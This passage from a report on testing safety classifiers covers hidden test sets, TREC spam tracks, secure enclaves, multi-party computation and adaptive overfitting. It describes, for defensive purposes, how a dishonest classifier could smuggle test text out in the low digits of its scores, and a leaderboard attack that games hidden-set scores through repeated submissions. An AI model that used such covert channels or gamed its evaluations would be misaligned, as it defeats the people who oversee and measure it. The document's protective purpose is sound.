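In *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack and Lynam explain that the rules barred filters from using the network, partly to protect privacy. Filters therefore couldn't consult online blacklists, so the test may have understated how well some filters worked in practice. A safety classifier that looks up a user's account history would have the same problem in a test without network access. The rules also limited each filter to a gigabyte of memory and two seconds per message, but the organisers didn't enforce these limits strictly in 2005, and one filter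 took 22 days to process a mailbox of 49,000 messages.

Because developers can't debug a failure on mail they can't see, the organisers ran a trial version of each group's filter on public samples before the real test and reported any problems. They released the main public collection only after the groups had submitted their final filters, so nobody could tune a filter to it. *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) kept that rule.

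### How far public and private results agreed

The 2005 public collection combined the energy company Enron's legitimate emails, which a US regulator had released, with newer spam from elsewhere. The organisers edited the spam to look as if Enron's server had received it in the same months as the legitimate emails. They then looked for clues that gave the spam away in the word lists that two filters had learned, and removed a handful, such as incorrect uses of daylight saving time.

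Cormack and Lynam expected the public results to look very different from the private ones. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the differences were no larger than those between one private mailbox and another. Their published rankings support this. Among the 46 filters that ran on all four collections, the rank correlation by AUC was between about 0.7 and 0.9 for the public collection and each mailbox, and about 0.7 for one mailbox and another.

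The error rates agreed less well. The table shows how much spam each filter missed when its threshold was set to misfile 0.1% of legitimate mail. It includes the best filter from each of the seven leading groups.

| Filter | Public | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijsSPAM2 | 1.8% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
| crmSPAM2 | 4.5% | 9.7% | 27.5% | 5.6% |
| lbSPAM2 | 5.2% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 20.5% |
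| tamSPAM1 | 6.9% | 6.5% | 40.5% | 17.4% |
| yorSPAM2 | 34.2% | 6.1% | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| kidSPAM1 | 34.9% | 83.6% | 99.2% | 62.6% |
| 621SPAM1 | 3.6% | 5.7% | 15.5% | 5.4% |

In 18 of the 21 comparisons, the filter missed more spam in the private mailbox than in the public collection. The best filter overall, ijsSPAM2, missed at least five times as much. The gap may have arisen because some clues survived in the edited spam, or because the public mail was easier to classify. The S. B. figures are also very noisy, because 0.1% of that person's legitimate mail is only six messages, so a few odd newsletters could move the threshold a long way. Still, anyone who relied on the public collection would have chosen a good filter but greatly overestimated its performance on private mail.

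The private mail also exposed a bug in 621SPAM1, which failed on every message larger than 100 kilobytes. The filter ranked 8th by AUC on the public collection but 40th on Mr. X's mail, which presumably contained more large messages. At the strict threshold in the table, it was still one of the better filters on that mailbox, so the fault was much easier to see in the AUC than in the miss rate.

One of the mailboxes, T. M., apparently belonged to an entrant, since the overview cites his web page as the source of the mail. His leading filter ranked 9th by AUC on that mailbox and between 14th and 18th on the other collections. The difference could easily be chance, but he had also used his own filter to check the labels. Someone who holds the test data and also competes in the test should have somebody else check the labels and watch the run.

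The track returned in 2006 with two public collections, one English and one Chinese, and newer private mail from S. B. and Mr. X. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* describes the results as generally consistent, although the Chinese mail was much easier to filter and S. B.'s was harder. Filters by Fidelis Assis had the highest AUC on the public English mail and on both private mailboxes. Testing on newer mail from the same people gave a rough measure of change over time. Cormack (2007) concluded in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that the new mail was no harder than the old and that spammers had not defeated filters that read a message's content. The filters had also changed, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of new filters from the effect of new mail.

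Twelve groups took part in the 2007 spam track, which used one public collection and more mail from Mr. X (Cormack, 2007, *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*). The public collection contained all 75,419 messages that one server received over three months (Cormack and Lynam, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*). Because its spam and legitimate mail came from the same server, the organisers didn't have to disguise one to match the other.

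### What the owner should send back

The owner of a hidden test set must decide how much detail to give developers. Totals alone don't help a developer see what went wrong. For S. B.'s mail, Cormack and Lynam also sorted the misclassified messages by type, such as personal letters, newsletters and phishing. Without reading any of the letters, a developer could learn from this that a filter was blocking personal letters. The owner of a safety test set could likewise sort errors by harm category, language and message length.

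If a test returns a score for every item, a dishonest developer could build a classifier that hides confidential test text in the last digits of its scores. A 32-bit score has room for four ordinary characters, so a few thousand scores could carry several pages. Error messages and crash reports can also leak text, even if the developer is honest. Rounding the scores reduces how much text they can carry, and returning only totals reduces it further.

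### Reserved collections and illegal material

An owner with a large collection of data can use different hidden tests for different classifiers. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection of medical images, reserves about a fifth of its images for testing and draws samples from this reserve to suit particular tasks.

Suppose a chat service has a reserve of 50,000 labelled conversations and wants to test a claim about Spanish medical questions. It could draw 3,000 acceptable and 200 harmful conversations of that kind and leave the rest for later tests. This sample would fit the claim better than a general test set would. But if the reserve contained only 40 harmful Spanish conversations about medicine, the service would have to collect more before it could estimate recall with much precision.

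Outsiders can usually test a classifier on child sexual abuse imagery lawfully only by sending it to the police or another authorised body, which runs the code and gives the researchers only summaries of the results. The researchers can't look at an image that the classifier got wrong, so they have to decide in advance which summaries might explain a failure. These could include error rates by image size, lighting or the number of people in the picture. Researchers should ideally test the code on lawful images first, because each failed run takes up the time of the few people who are allowed to handle the illegal ones.

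### Tests at several sites

When several organisations each have part of the data and none can share it, each can run the classifier on its own items and return only the totals. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI this way.

The sites should return counts as well as percentages. Here are invented results from three companies that tested the same classifier at the same threshold:

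| Company | Harmful items | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| B | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| C | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| All items together | 600 | 550 | 91.7% |

The average of the three recalls is 85%, well below the 91.7% for all the items together. Which figure to use depends on whether the claim is about the average company (85%) or the average harmful item (91.7%), though neither is reliable for a company that resembles B.

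The AUCs at separate sites are not enough to calculate the overall AUC. Suppose that all acceptable items at one site score 0.1 and all harmful ones score 0.4, while at another site the scores are 0.6 and 0.9. Each site has a perfect AUC of 1. If both sites have the same number of each kind of item, the AUC for all the items together is only 0.75, because the harmful items at the first site score below the acceptable items at the second. Each site can instead return the number of harmful and acceptable items in each of, say, 100 score ranges. Adding up these counts makes it possible to calculate the overall AUC and the error rates at any threshold that falls between two ranges.

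Small counts can reveal individual items. If a hospital reports that a category had one harmful message and that the classifier caught none, everyone learns that the classifier missed that message. To prevent this, sites can agree to merge any category that has fewer than, for example, ten items into another. They also need to label their items by the same policy, or their recalls won't be comparable.

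### When the classifier is secret too

In all these arrangements, whoever holds the data gets a copy of the classifier. Many developers won't allow that, because the classifier is valuable and anyone with a copy can try attacks on it in private until one works. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to run a test when the test items, the model or both are secret. It discusses language models, but the same choices apply to classifiers.

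| Who runs the test | What stays secret | What the arrangement depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, through its own interface | The classifier | The developer doesn't keep or use the items |
| The owner of the test set | The items | The owner doesn't misuse the classifier and reports the results honestly |
| A third party | Both | The third party is honest and keeps its machines secure |
| A secure enclave | Both | The hardware and the approved software are sound |
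| Both sides together, with cryptography | Both | The cryptography is sound and, in the fastest systems, both sides follow the procedure |

If both sides trust the same third party, they probably don't need anything more complicated than having it run the test. A government institute, for example, could load the classifier and the test items onto a machine without a network connection, run the test and delete everything. The other two methods are for people who can't agree on a third party, or who worry that somebody might break into its machines.

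### Running a test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. The two sides also need evidence that the enclave is running the software they agreed on. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes software for such tests, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

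1. **Start the enclave.** The developer and the tester agree on the test, and one of them rents the machine. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. **Measure the software.** As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the test program, the layer below it computes its hash.
3. **Attest to the measurements.** The chip signs the list of hashes with a key based on secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. Certificates from the manufacturer allow anyone to check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
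4. **Check the report.** Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects. To find out which software a hash belongs to, it can rebuild the software from the public source code and hash the result. Each side also supplies a random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can send it an old one.
5. **Upload the files.** The developer sends the classifier and the tester sends the items and labels. Both encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them.
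6. **Approve the code.** Each side reads the code that the other wants to run. It can hide trade secrets in its own code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. **Run the test.** Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

The enclave keeps the test items confidential only if the approved code does not reveal them in its output. If the code's report includes every misclassified item, the developer will receive those items. Both sides therefore need to check exactly what the results will contain.

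The protection also requires some trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could defeat it by working together. A flaw in any layer of the software or a leak of the chip's secrets could also expose the data. The lowest layers are closed-source firmware that outsiders can't rebuild, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer's account of what they do.

### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

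Trask and colleagues tried this on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with AILuminate's reserve prompts. An earlier trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, so it hadn't protected anything very valuable. This time both the model and the prompts were secret. The team ran the model in an enclave on Google's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 chip. Staff at AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Working with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the team also ran a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

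The researchers report no scores for the model. They were testing whether two organisations would trust the procedure with their secrets, and both did, although the procedure had several gaps:

- Gemini's software included proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
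- Outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code, because building it requires private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These gaps matter more because Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. AVERI wanted to keep the prompts from Google but had to rely on Google to confirm that the enclave was sound. An evaluator who trusted Google that far might have accepted a contract and a promise not to keep logs instead. The enclave still made accidental leaks, which are probably more common than deliberate ones, much less likely. An evaluator who wants protection from deliberate copying should use a cloud that the model's developer doesn't run, or at least have someone else verify the attestation.

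The legal agreements and the code review took the longest. The researchers estimated the extra computing at less than 5%, citing earlier measurements by NVIDIA.

### What is easier with a small classifier

Testing a small safety classifier could avoid some of these problems. Many classifiers run on standard open-source software, so their developers can show the tester all the code and keep only the weights secret. A small classifier also fits easily on one machine, while the researchers expect the largest language models to need many enclaves working together.

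A classifier is also easier to grade than a chatbot, because the enclave itself can compare the classifier's outputs with the labels and release only the counts. AVERI's staff had to read the chatbot's answers outside the enclave to judge them.

Probes don't get most of these advantages. A linear probe is tiny, but it takes a language model's activations as input, so that model has to be in the enclave too. Computing the activations outside the enclave would require the developer to see the test items. A judge that is a large language model has the same size problem as Gemini.

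Testing a small classifier takes as much legal work as testing a large one. For a small company with a modest filter, a confidentiality agreement with a tester who simply runs the filter may be good enough.

### Computing on data that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets two sides calculate a result together without either showing its data to the other or to a trusted machine. For example, a tester with the secret number 7 can split it into 52 and −45, keep the 52, and send the −45 to the developer. If the split is random, the developer learns nothing about the 7. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The developer splits the classifier's weights in the same way. To add two secret numbers, each side adds the parts it holds, and adding the two sums gives the answer. Multiplication requires the two sides to exchange messages, and a neural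 network needs an enormous number of multiplications.

Rajore and colleagues measured how long this takes on H100 machines. BERT-base is a small language model that developers often adapt for classification, and Llama 2 7B is a larger one that generates text. The times are for one 100-token item, and the last column covers a whole test set.

| Model and number of items | Ordinary run | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Data moved, multi-party |
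|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1,821 | 1.4 ms | 1.6 ms | 1.3 s | 1,442 GB |
| Llama 2 7B, 5,153 | 53.0 ms | 53.5 ms | 12.3 s | 198,997 GB |

The enclave adds very little time. Multi-party computation makes BERT-base run nearly a thousand times slower, but a test with 3,000 acceptable and 200 harmful items would still take only about 70 minutes and move about 2.5 terabytes of data. A company could easily manage that once for an important test. It would be much harder with a large judge or with prompts thousands of times longer.

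The method assumes that both sides know the classifier's design, though not its weights. The most efficient systems also assume that both sides follow the procedure, but others protect against cheating.

### Proving that the result is right

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation on secret data correctly, without revealing the data. South and colleagues' system for proving the scores of secret models, described in the previous section, uses public test inputs. Keeping both the classifier and the test items secret is harder, because whoever produces an ordinary proof needs all the data used in the calculation. A developer who produces the proof therefore sees the test items, and a tester who produces it needs the classifier.

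Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore most useful for convincing outsiders. Suppose a tester already has a copy of the classifier and has published hashes of the classifier and the test set. The tester could then use a proof to show the public that this classifier got the reported score on this test set, while keeping both secret.

| | Secure enclave | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof |
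|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the two sides' data from each other | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Extra cost | Small | Large | Large |
| What outsiders can check | The attested software, if they get the report | Little, without additional proofs | The calculation on the committed data |
| Main thing to trust | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software | The cryptography, and often that both sides follow the procedure | The cryptography and the published hashes |

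A dishonest owner might show an auditor a good test set and then run the test with a bad one. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner commit to one set in advance and give a zero-knowledge proof that the test used it. In an enclave, the software can check the uploaded set against the published commitment, so the proof is unnecessary.

The classifier needs the same check, because a developer could upload a slower, more careful classifier than the one its customers get. If the enclave publishes a hash of the weights and settings along with the score, an auditor with access to the live service can later check whether the service runs the classifier that was tested.

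### Checking the hidden data themselves

Even if a secret test is run perfectly, none of these methods shows that its items resemble real use or that their labels are correct.

The private mailboxes were real, but S. B.'s was unusual because four mailing lists and three frequent correspondents accounted for about 60% of its legitimate messages. A filter that learned to recognise those seven sources would do well on that mailbox but might do badly on almost anyone else's.

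Some of Mr. X's labels were wrong at first. Cormack and Lynam had started with his spam filter's classifications, corrected only where he had noticed and reported a mistake. They then ran several filters on the mail, and a person rechecked each message where a filter's result differed from the label. They repeated this until no labels changed, and found 421 spam messages that had been labeled legitimate. With the original labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to misfile about 4.5% of legitimate messages. Labels that companies take from user complaints are likely to contain similar errors. As with the DNA screening tools, this kind of check can't find a wrong label if every filter makes the same mistake.

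An auditor can do some checks without reading the items. Rajore and colleagues point out that an enclave or multi-party computation can run an audit the same way it runs a test, and release only the outcome. The audit program could count duplicates, compare the mix of languages with the owner's description, or run reference classifiers to measure difficulty. Qualified people still have to read a random sample to check the labels, as the previous section explains.

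To check whether the test items resemble real use, the auditor needs real messages to compare them with. A chat service could upload a random sample of its recent messages to the same enclave, where a program could compare their lengths, languages and topics with those of the test items. The program could also train a simple model to tell the two sets apart. If the model succeeds easily, the test items differ from real messages, and the owner should find out how. If it fails, they may still differ in ways that a simple model can't detect.

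## Limiting what repeated testing gives away

Even if an enclave hides every item, developers can learn something about the items from the scores that leave it. They learn very little from one score, but a developer who tests dozens of versions can find one that happens to suit the hidden items. Repeated feedback from the same test set can therefore produce gains that don't carry over to new data, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

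### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose 100 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, and a tester runs them all on the same 1,000 items. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier will score about 92.4%, which is 2.4 points above its true accuracy, even if nobody cheats and each score is measured correctly.

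Small test sets make this worse. If the 100 classifiers all have 90% recall and the test has only 200 harmful items, the highest measured recall will be about 5 points too high.

Repeated testing also weakens claims that false alarms are rare. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 acceptable items. If a developer tries 20 such versions with independent errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one will raise no false alarms.

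Versions of the same classifier usually fail on many of the same items, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the excess from 2.4 points to 1.2. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this similarity as a reason that reusing a test set often does less harm than theory allows.

### Feedback that guides the next submission

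In these examples, nobody used a score to design the next classifier. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much difference this can make. It was designed for contests in which entrants submit a list of labels:

1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists give it.

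Each kept list is slightly better than chance on the hidden items, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. Here are the expected scores on 1,000 hidden items:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

Only the last submission uses any feedback. On new items, its accuracy would still be 50%.

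The attack also works when the owner runs the classifiers and nobody else sees the test messages. A developer can submit programs that compute a random-looking label from the text of each message, and then submit a program that takes a majority vote among the highest-scoring ones.

Honest developers can do something similar without noticing if they keep every change to the training data that raises the test score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated much the same process. Their analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The analyst built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets, and it scored over 63% on the held-out set.

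Feedback is harder to correct for because the tester has to allow for every classifier the developer might have submitted. Ten yes-or-no replies can lead to 1,024 different next submissions, and ten exact scores can lead to far more.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it is clearly better than the old one:

1. Choose a margin, such as 1 percentage point.
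2. Publish the first submission's error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Measure the error rate of each new submission on the hidden set.
4. If it is below the best published rate by more than the margin, round it in the same way and publish it as the new best.
5. Otherwise, show the old best again.

If the margin is 1 point and the best error rate so far is 8%, a developer whose new version has an error rate of 7.4% sees 8% again, while one whose version reaches 6.8% sees 7%. The error rate can fall by a full point only a limited number of times, so most replies are repeats and reveal little to an attacker.

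With k submissions and n test items, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the developer chooses the submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack above can produce an error on the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

The guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 100 submissions and 1,000 items, even the best choice of margin guarantees only that the published error rate is within about 33 percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence. If the 100 classifiers were fixed in advance, a standard bound would guarantee that their measured error rates are within about 6 points.

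The Ladder did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack against a hidden set of 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder changed only a few places among the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant.

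These experiments used a version that sets its own margin. It compares the new submission with the previous best, item by item, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If two classifiers disagree on 40 of 1,000 items, the margin is about 0.63 percentage points, so the new one has to correct at least seven more errors than it introduces.

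The main drawback is that developers can't see small improvements. A developer who makes three real gains of half a point each may see the reported score change only once. Developers can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

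A safety classifier has two error rates, so the owner has to combine them into one figure, such as the expected loss per item, or run a separate Ladder for each. The proof covers averages over items, so it doesn't apply to the AUC, which compares pairs of items. Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021) study repeated testing with the AUC in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*.

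### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a different remedy, called Thresholdout. The developer has a training set, and the owner has a hidden set and a budget. For each classifier, the owner does the following:

1. Measure its accuracy on both sets.
2. Add random noise to a fixed threshold, such as 4 percentage points.
3. If the two accuracies differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the training accuracy.
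4. If they differ by more, return the hidden accuracy with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose a classifier is 93% accurate on the training set and 91% on the hidden set. The developer will usually get 93% back and learn only that the hidden-set accuracy is close to that. If the training accuracy is 99% instead, the developer will get something like 91.4%, which uses up one of the limited number of such answers the owner can give.

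The noise provides differential privacy, which means no single item can change the answers much. The developer can learn how the classifier does on the population, but very little about particular items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that this protection holds even when people combine many answers and choose each question after seeing the previous answer, although it weakens with each answer.

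In theory, the number of questions the owner can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided few of them use up the budget. But the theorem requires about 55 million hidden items to guarantee, at 95% confidence, answers within 5 points for 100 classifiers with a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend those settings for direct use. With much looser settings and 10,000 hidden items, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their simulation. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

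A threshold of 4 points is too coarse for checking a false positive rate of 0.1%. Modern classifiers also often label their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The owner can avoid this by using a public practice set instead of the training set, which the theorem allows.

### Answering only pass or fail

If the claim is fixed in advance, the owner can report only whether each classifier passed and stop testing at the first pass. Every reply before that is "fail", so the replies can't guide the developer's choice of what to submit next. The developer could therefore have listed all the submissions beforehand, and the owner only has to correct for the number of classifiers on that list.

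If the developer has one attempt, a classifier must process 2,995 acceptable items without a false alarm to support the claim that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. If the developer has ten attempts, the owner divides the permitted 5% chance of error by ten, which raises the requirement to 5,296 items. For 100 attempts, the requirement is 7,598 items. This protection is easy to provide where acceptable items are plentiful, but a developer who fails learns almost nothing about how to improve.

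*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, 2022) discusses a less strict method for software that developers keep updating. The owner of the test data rounds the results to a grid and corrects for the number of modifications the developer might submit.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Kaggle usually shows scores on one part of the test set during a contest and ranks the entrants on the other part at the end. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in about a hundred contests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says that the public rankings predicted the final ones remarkably well. These contests are better evidence on whether repeated testing causes overfitting than the deepfake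 challenges, whose organisers made the hidden data different on purpose.

Blum and Hardt's suggested explanation is that entrants are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they use the score only to check whether their latest version is clearly better than their previous best.

Automatic tuning can also be fairly harmless. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), about 60% of tuning runs ended with settings that did at least as well on separate test data as any they had found earlier. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes. Safety classifiers usually have only two, so they get less of this protection.

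*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives more cause for concern, because it shows that some companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by the votes of people who compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

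To test the effect of luck alone, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing the better version is reasonable, but its published score is still likely to be too high unless the company tests that version again on new votes.

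The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper says in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best simulated score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Tests of safety classifiers resemble Chatbot Arena more than Kaggle in that a company can often decide which results the public sees. They also tend to have few harmful items. The developer of filter A, the invented product, had 22 attempts at a test with 800 harmful items in eight categories. If all 22 versions had a true recall of 90% and independent errors, the highest measured overall recall would be about 2 points too high. In a single category of 100 items, the highest would be 5 to 6 points too high. These overestimates would be smaller if the versions were similar, and could be larger if the developer used each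 score to plan the next version.

I therefore expect the reassuring Kaggle results to hold for a large set of acceptable messages, but not for a small set of weapons requests.

### Rules for the owner

Most owners can get much of the benefit of these methods from simple rules:

- Limit the number of attempts per organisation, and publish how many each has used. Singh and colleagues suggest at most three private versions at a time, for example, and want every score published permanently.
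- Round the scores to about the size of their standard error. For 90% recall on 200 harmful items, this means the nearest 2 points. Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places gave no protection against the attack.
- Never say which items a classifier got wrong. Even errors by category add several scores to each reply, so it is safer to give those for practice items only.
- Keep a second hidden set and open it once, for one classifier chosen beforehand. Running ten equally good finalists on 200 harmful items would again make the best recall about 3 points too high.
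- Replace the items on a schedule.

If harmful items are scarce, creating a second set leaves fewer for the first. Splitting the available items in half makes the confidence interval from each half about 40% wider than the interval from the full set.

If entrants must receive the test items, the owner can limit how long they have them. In the NTIRE 2026 deepfake challenge, Hopf and colleagues released 1,000 unlabelled test images 24 hours before the deadline and allowed each team one submission. They admit that a team could still have labelled the images by hand, so they also ran the leading teams' code on a private set. A short window would protect text prompts less well, because a language model can label 1,000 of them in minutes.

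*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and replacing the one in use after each round, with the old one becoming validation data. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes several ways to divide new data as they arrive, including a "serial waterfall". *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* explains that when MIDRC, the US medical image collection, receives new images of a known patient, it puts them with that patient's earlier images, in either the public part or the reserve. A chat service could likewise keep each user's conversations together, so that developers never train on a conversation from a person whose other conversations are in the test.

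### Counting how often items are reused

The samples that MIDRC draws from its reserve for different tests can contain the same images, so a developer who returns for several tests may gradually learn about the reserve. Researchers working with the collection measure this reuse with the load factor, a term borrowed from the design of computer storage tables. For samples of equal size, it is

load factor = number of samples × items per sample / items in the reserve

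The load factor is the average number of test samples that have included each item. Suppose a chat service has 50,000 labelled conversations in reserve and has drawn 20 samples of 3,200. The load factor for the whole reserve is 1.28. But if each sample included 200 harmful Spanish conversations about medicine and the reserve has only 400 of those, their load factor is 10, and any two samples would share about 100 of them. The owner should therefore calculate the load factor for each stratum.

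In a trial with a predictor of COVID-19 severity from chest X-rays, the AUC varied less between samples as the load factor rose, and varied little at load factors well above 1. This is presumably because larger samples give steadier results and also use each image more often. The trial doesn't show that a high load factor is safe, because the load factor counts how often items are used and doesn't measure how much the developer learns from each use. An owner who reports only pass or fail can reuse items far more often than one who returns detailed scores.

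### Detecting a worn-out test set

To find out whether a test set has worn out, the owner can add fresh items in every round and compare scores on the old and fresh ones. The fresh items should match the old ones in difficulty, which anchor items can help to check. The owner also needs a control, such as an old classifier that nobody has changed since before the first round. Here are invented recall figures:

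| Round | Filter A, old items | Filter A, fresh items | Filter A's gap | Control's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 87% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 91% | 88% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 94% | 89% | 5 points | 2 points |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 7 points | 2 points |

Filter A's gap grew by 6 points and the control's by only 1, so most of the growth in filter A's gap probably comes from fitting the old items. If both gaps had grown equally, the cause might have been new kinds of attack making the fresh items harder each time. The comparison doesn't show whether the developer used repeated scores or obtained some of the items, but the owner should retire the old set in either case.

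The fresh items must be new in each round, or repeated use will make them unreliable too. With 200 old and 200 fresh harmful items, the 7-point gap in round 4 has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Reliably detecting a 2-point gap would take about 3,500 harmful items in each group. Few owners have that many, so they should replace small strata on a schedule rather than wait for a gap to appear.

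## Estimating performance in real use

Replacing overused items helps keep a test reliable, but even a fresh test set has a different mix of items from the one the classifier handles in real use. Evaluators can sometimes adjust for this difference and calculate real-use performance from the test results. When they can't, someone has to label real traffic to measure it.

### Three kinds of change

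The base rate in real use may differ from that in the test data. If nothing else differs, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, and putting the real-use base rate into the precision formula gives the new precision.

The mix of inputs may also differ within each class. For example, more of the harmful requests in real use may be disguised, or more of the acceptable messages may be security questions. The classifier treats each kind of message as it did in the test, but its average recall and false positive rate change. If the tester knows the new mix, they can correct for this by weighting the test results to match it.

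Finally, people may change what counts as harmful. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a clause to a written policy. The clause forbids an assistant to agree to a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one public dataset, two classifiers not trained on such a rule caught a smaller share of violations of the new clause than of the old ones, by about 12 percentage points. Weighting the old test data can't reveal this drop, because the old labels count these answers as acceptable. The tester has to relabel every item that the new clause might affect.

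### Weighting by kind of request

Here is a test in which most of the harmful items are plain requests, while most of the harmful requests in use are disguised:

| Kind of request | Recall | Share of harmful test items | Share of harmful requests in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Disguised | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall recall | | 90.4% | 71.4% |

To get the last figure, the tester multiplies the recall for each kind of harmful message by that kind's share of harmful messages in real use, then adds the results: 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 60% = 71.4%. The tester can calculate the false positive rate in the same way, using kinds of acceptable message instead.

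The weighted figure is less certain than the original because it depends mostly on the small number of disguised items. If the test has 160 plain items and 40 disguised ones, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points on the original 90.4% and about 11 points on the weighted 71.4%. A tester who expects many disguised requests in real use should collect more of them from the start.

The mix of harmful requests in real use is also hard to measure. The requests that the classifier flags are a biased sample, since it misses a larger share of disguised requests than of plain ones. Out of 300 plain and 700 disguised requests, this classifier would flag 294 and 420, so disguised requests would appear to make up 59% of harmful requests instead of 70%. Dividing each count by the classifier's recall for that type of request gives back the 300 and 700, but only if recall is the same in real use as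 in the test.

It may not hold, because "disguised" covers different kinds of attack. In the Gemini tests, the selected probe caught nearly all attacks that used known jailbreaks but missed many of those rewritten as stories. A test set that contained only known jailbreaks would overstate recall for attacks rewritten as stories, however the tester weighted it.

Weighting doesn't work for kinds of input missing from the test, because there are no results to weight. Suppose a tenth of the harmful requests in real use are in a language missing from the test, and the rest are 30% plain and 70% disguised. Overall recall could then be from 64.3%, if the classifier misses every request in that language, to 74.3%, if it catches them all. The range is always as wide as the missing share, so if 40% of harmful requests were of kinds missing from the test, it would be from 43% to 83%.

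### Letting a model choose the weights

If the tester can't name the kinds of input that differ between the test data and real use, they can use a model to compare test items with live ones and give more weight to the test items that look most like live traffic. Leong (2026) tried this with four classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The weights were meant to adjust a method that lists every label that can't be ruled out for an item, with the aim of including the correct label 90% of the time.

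For three of the four classifiers, the model separated old items from new ones perfectly and scored no old item as similar to the new traffic. Practically all the old items got the lowest weight allowed, and giving every item the same weight has almost the same effect as not weighting at all. The software gave no warning.

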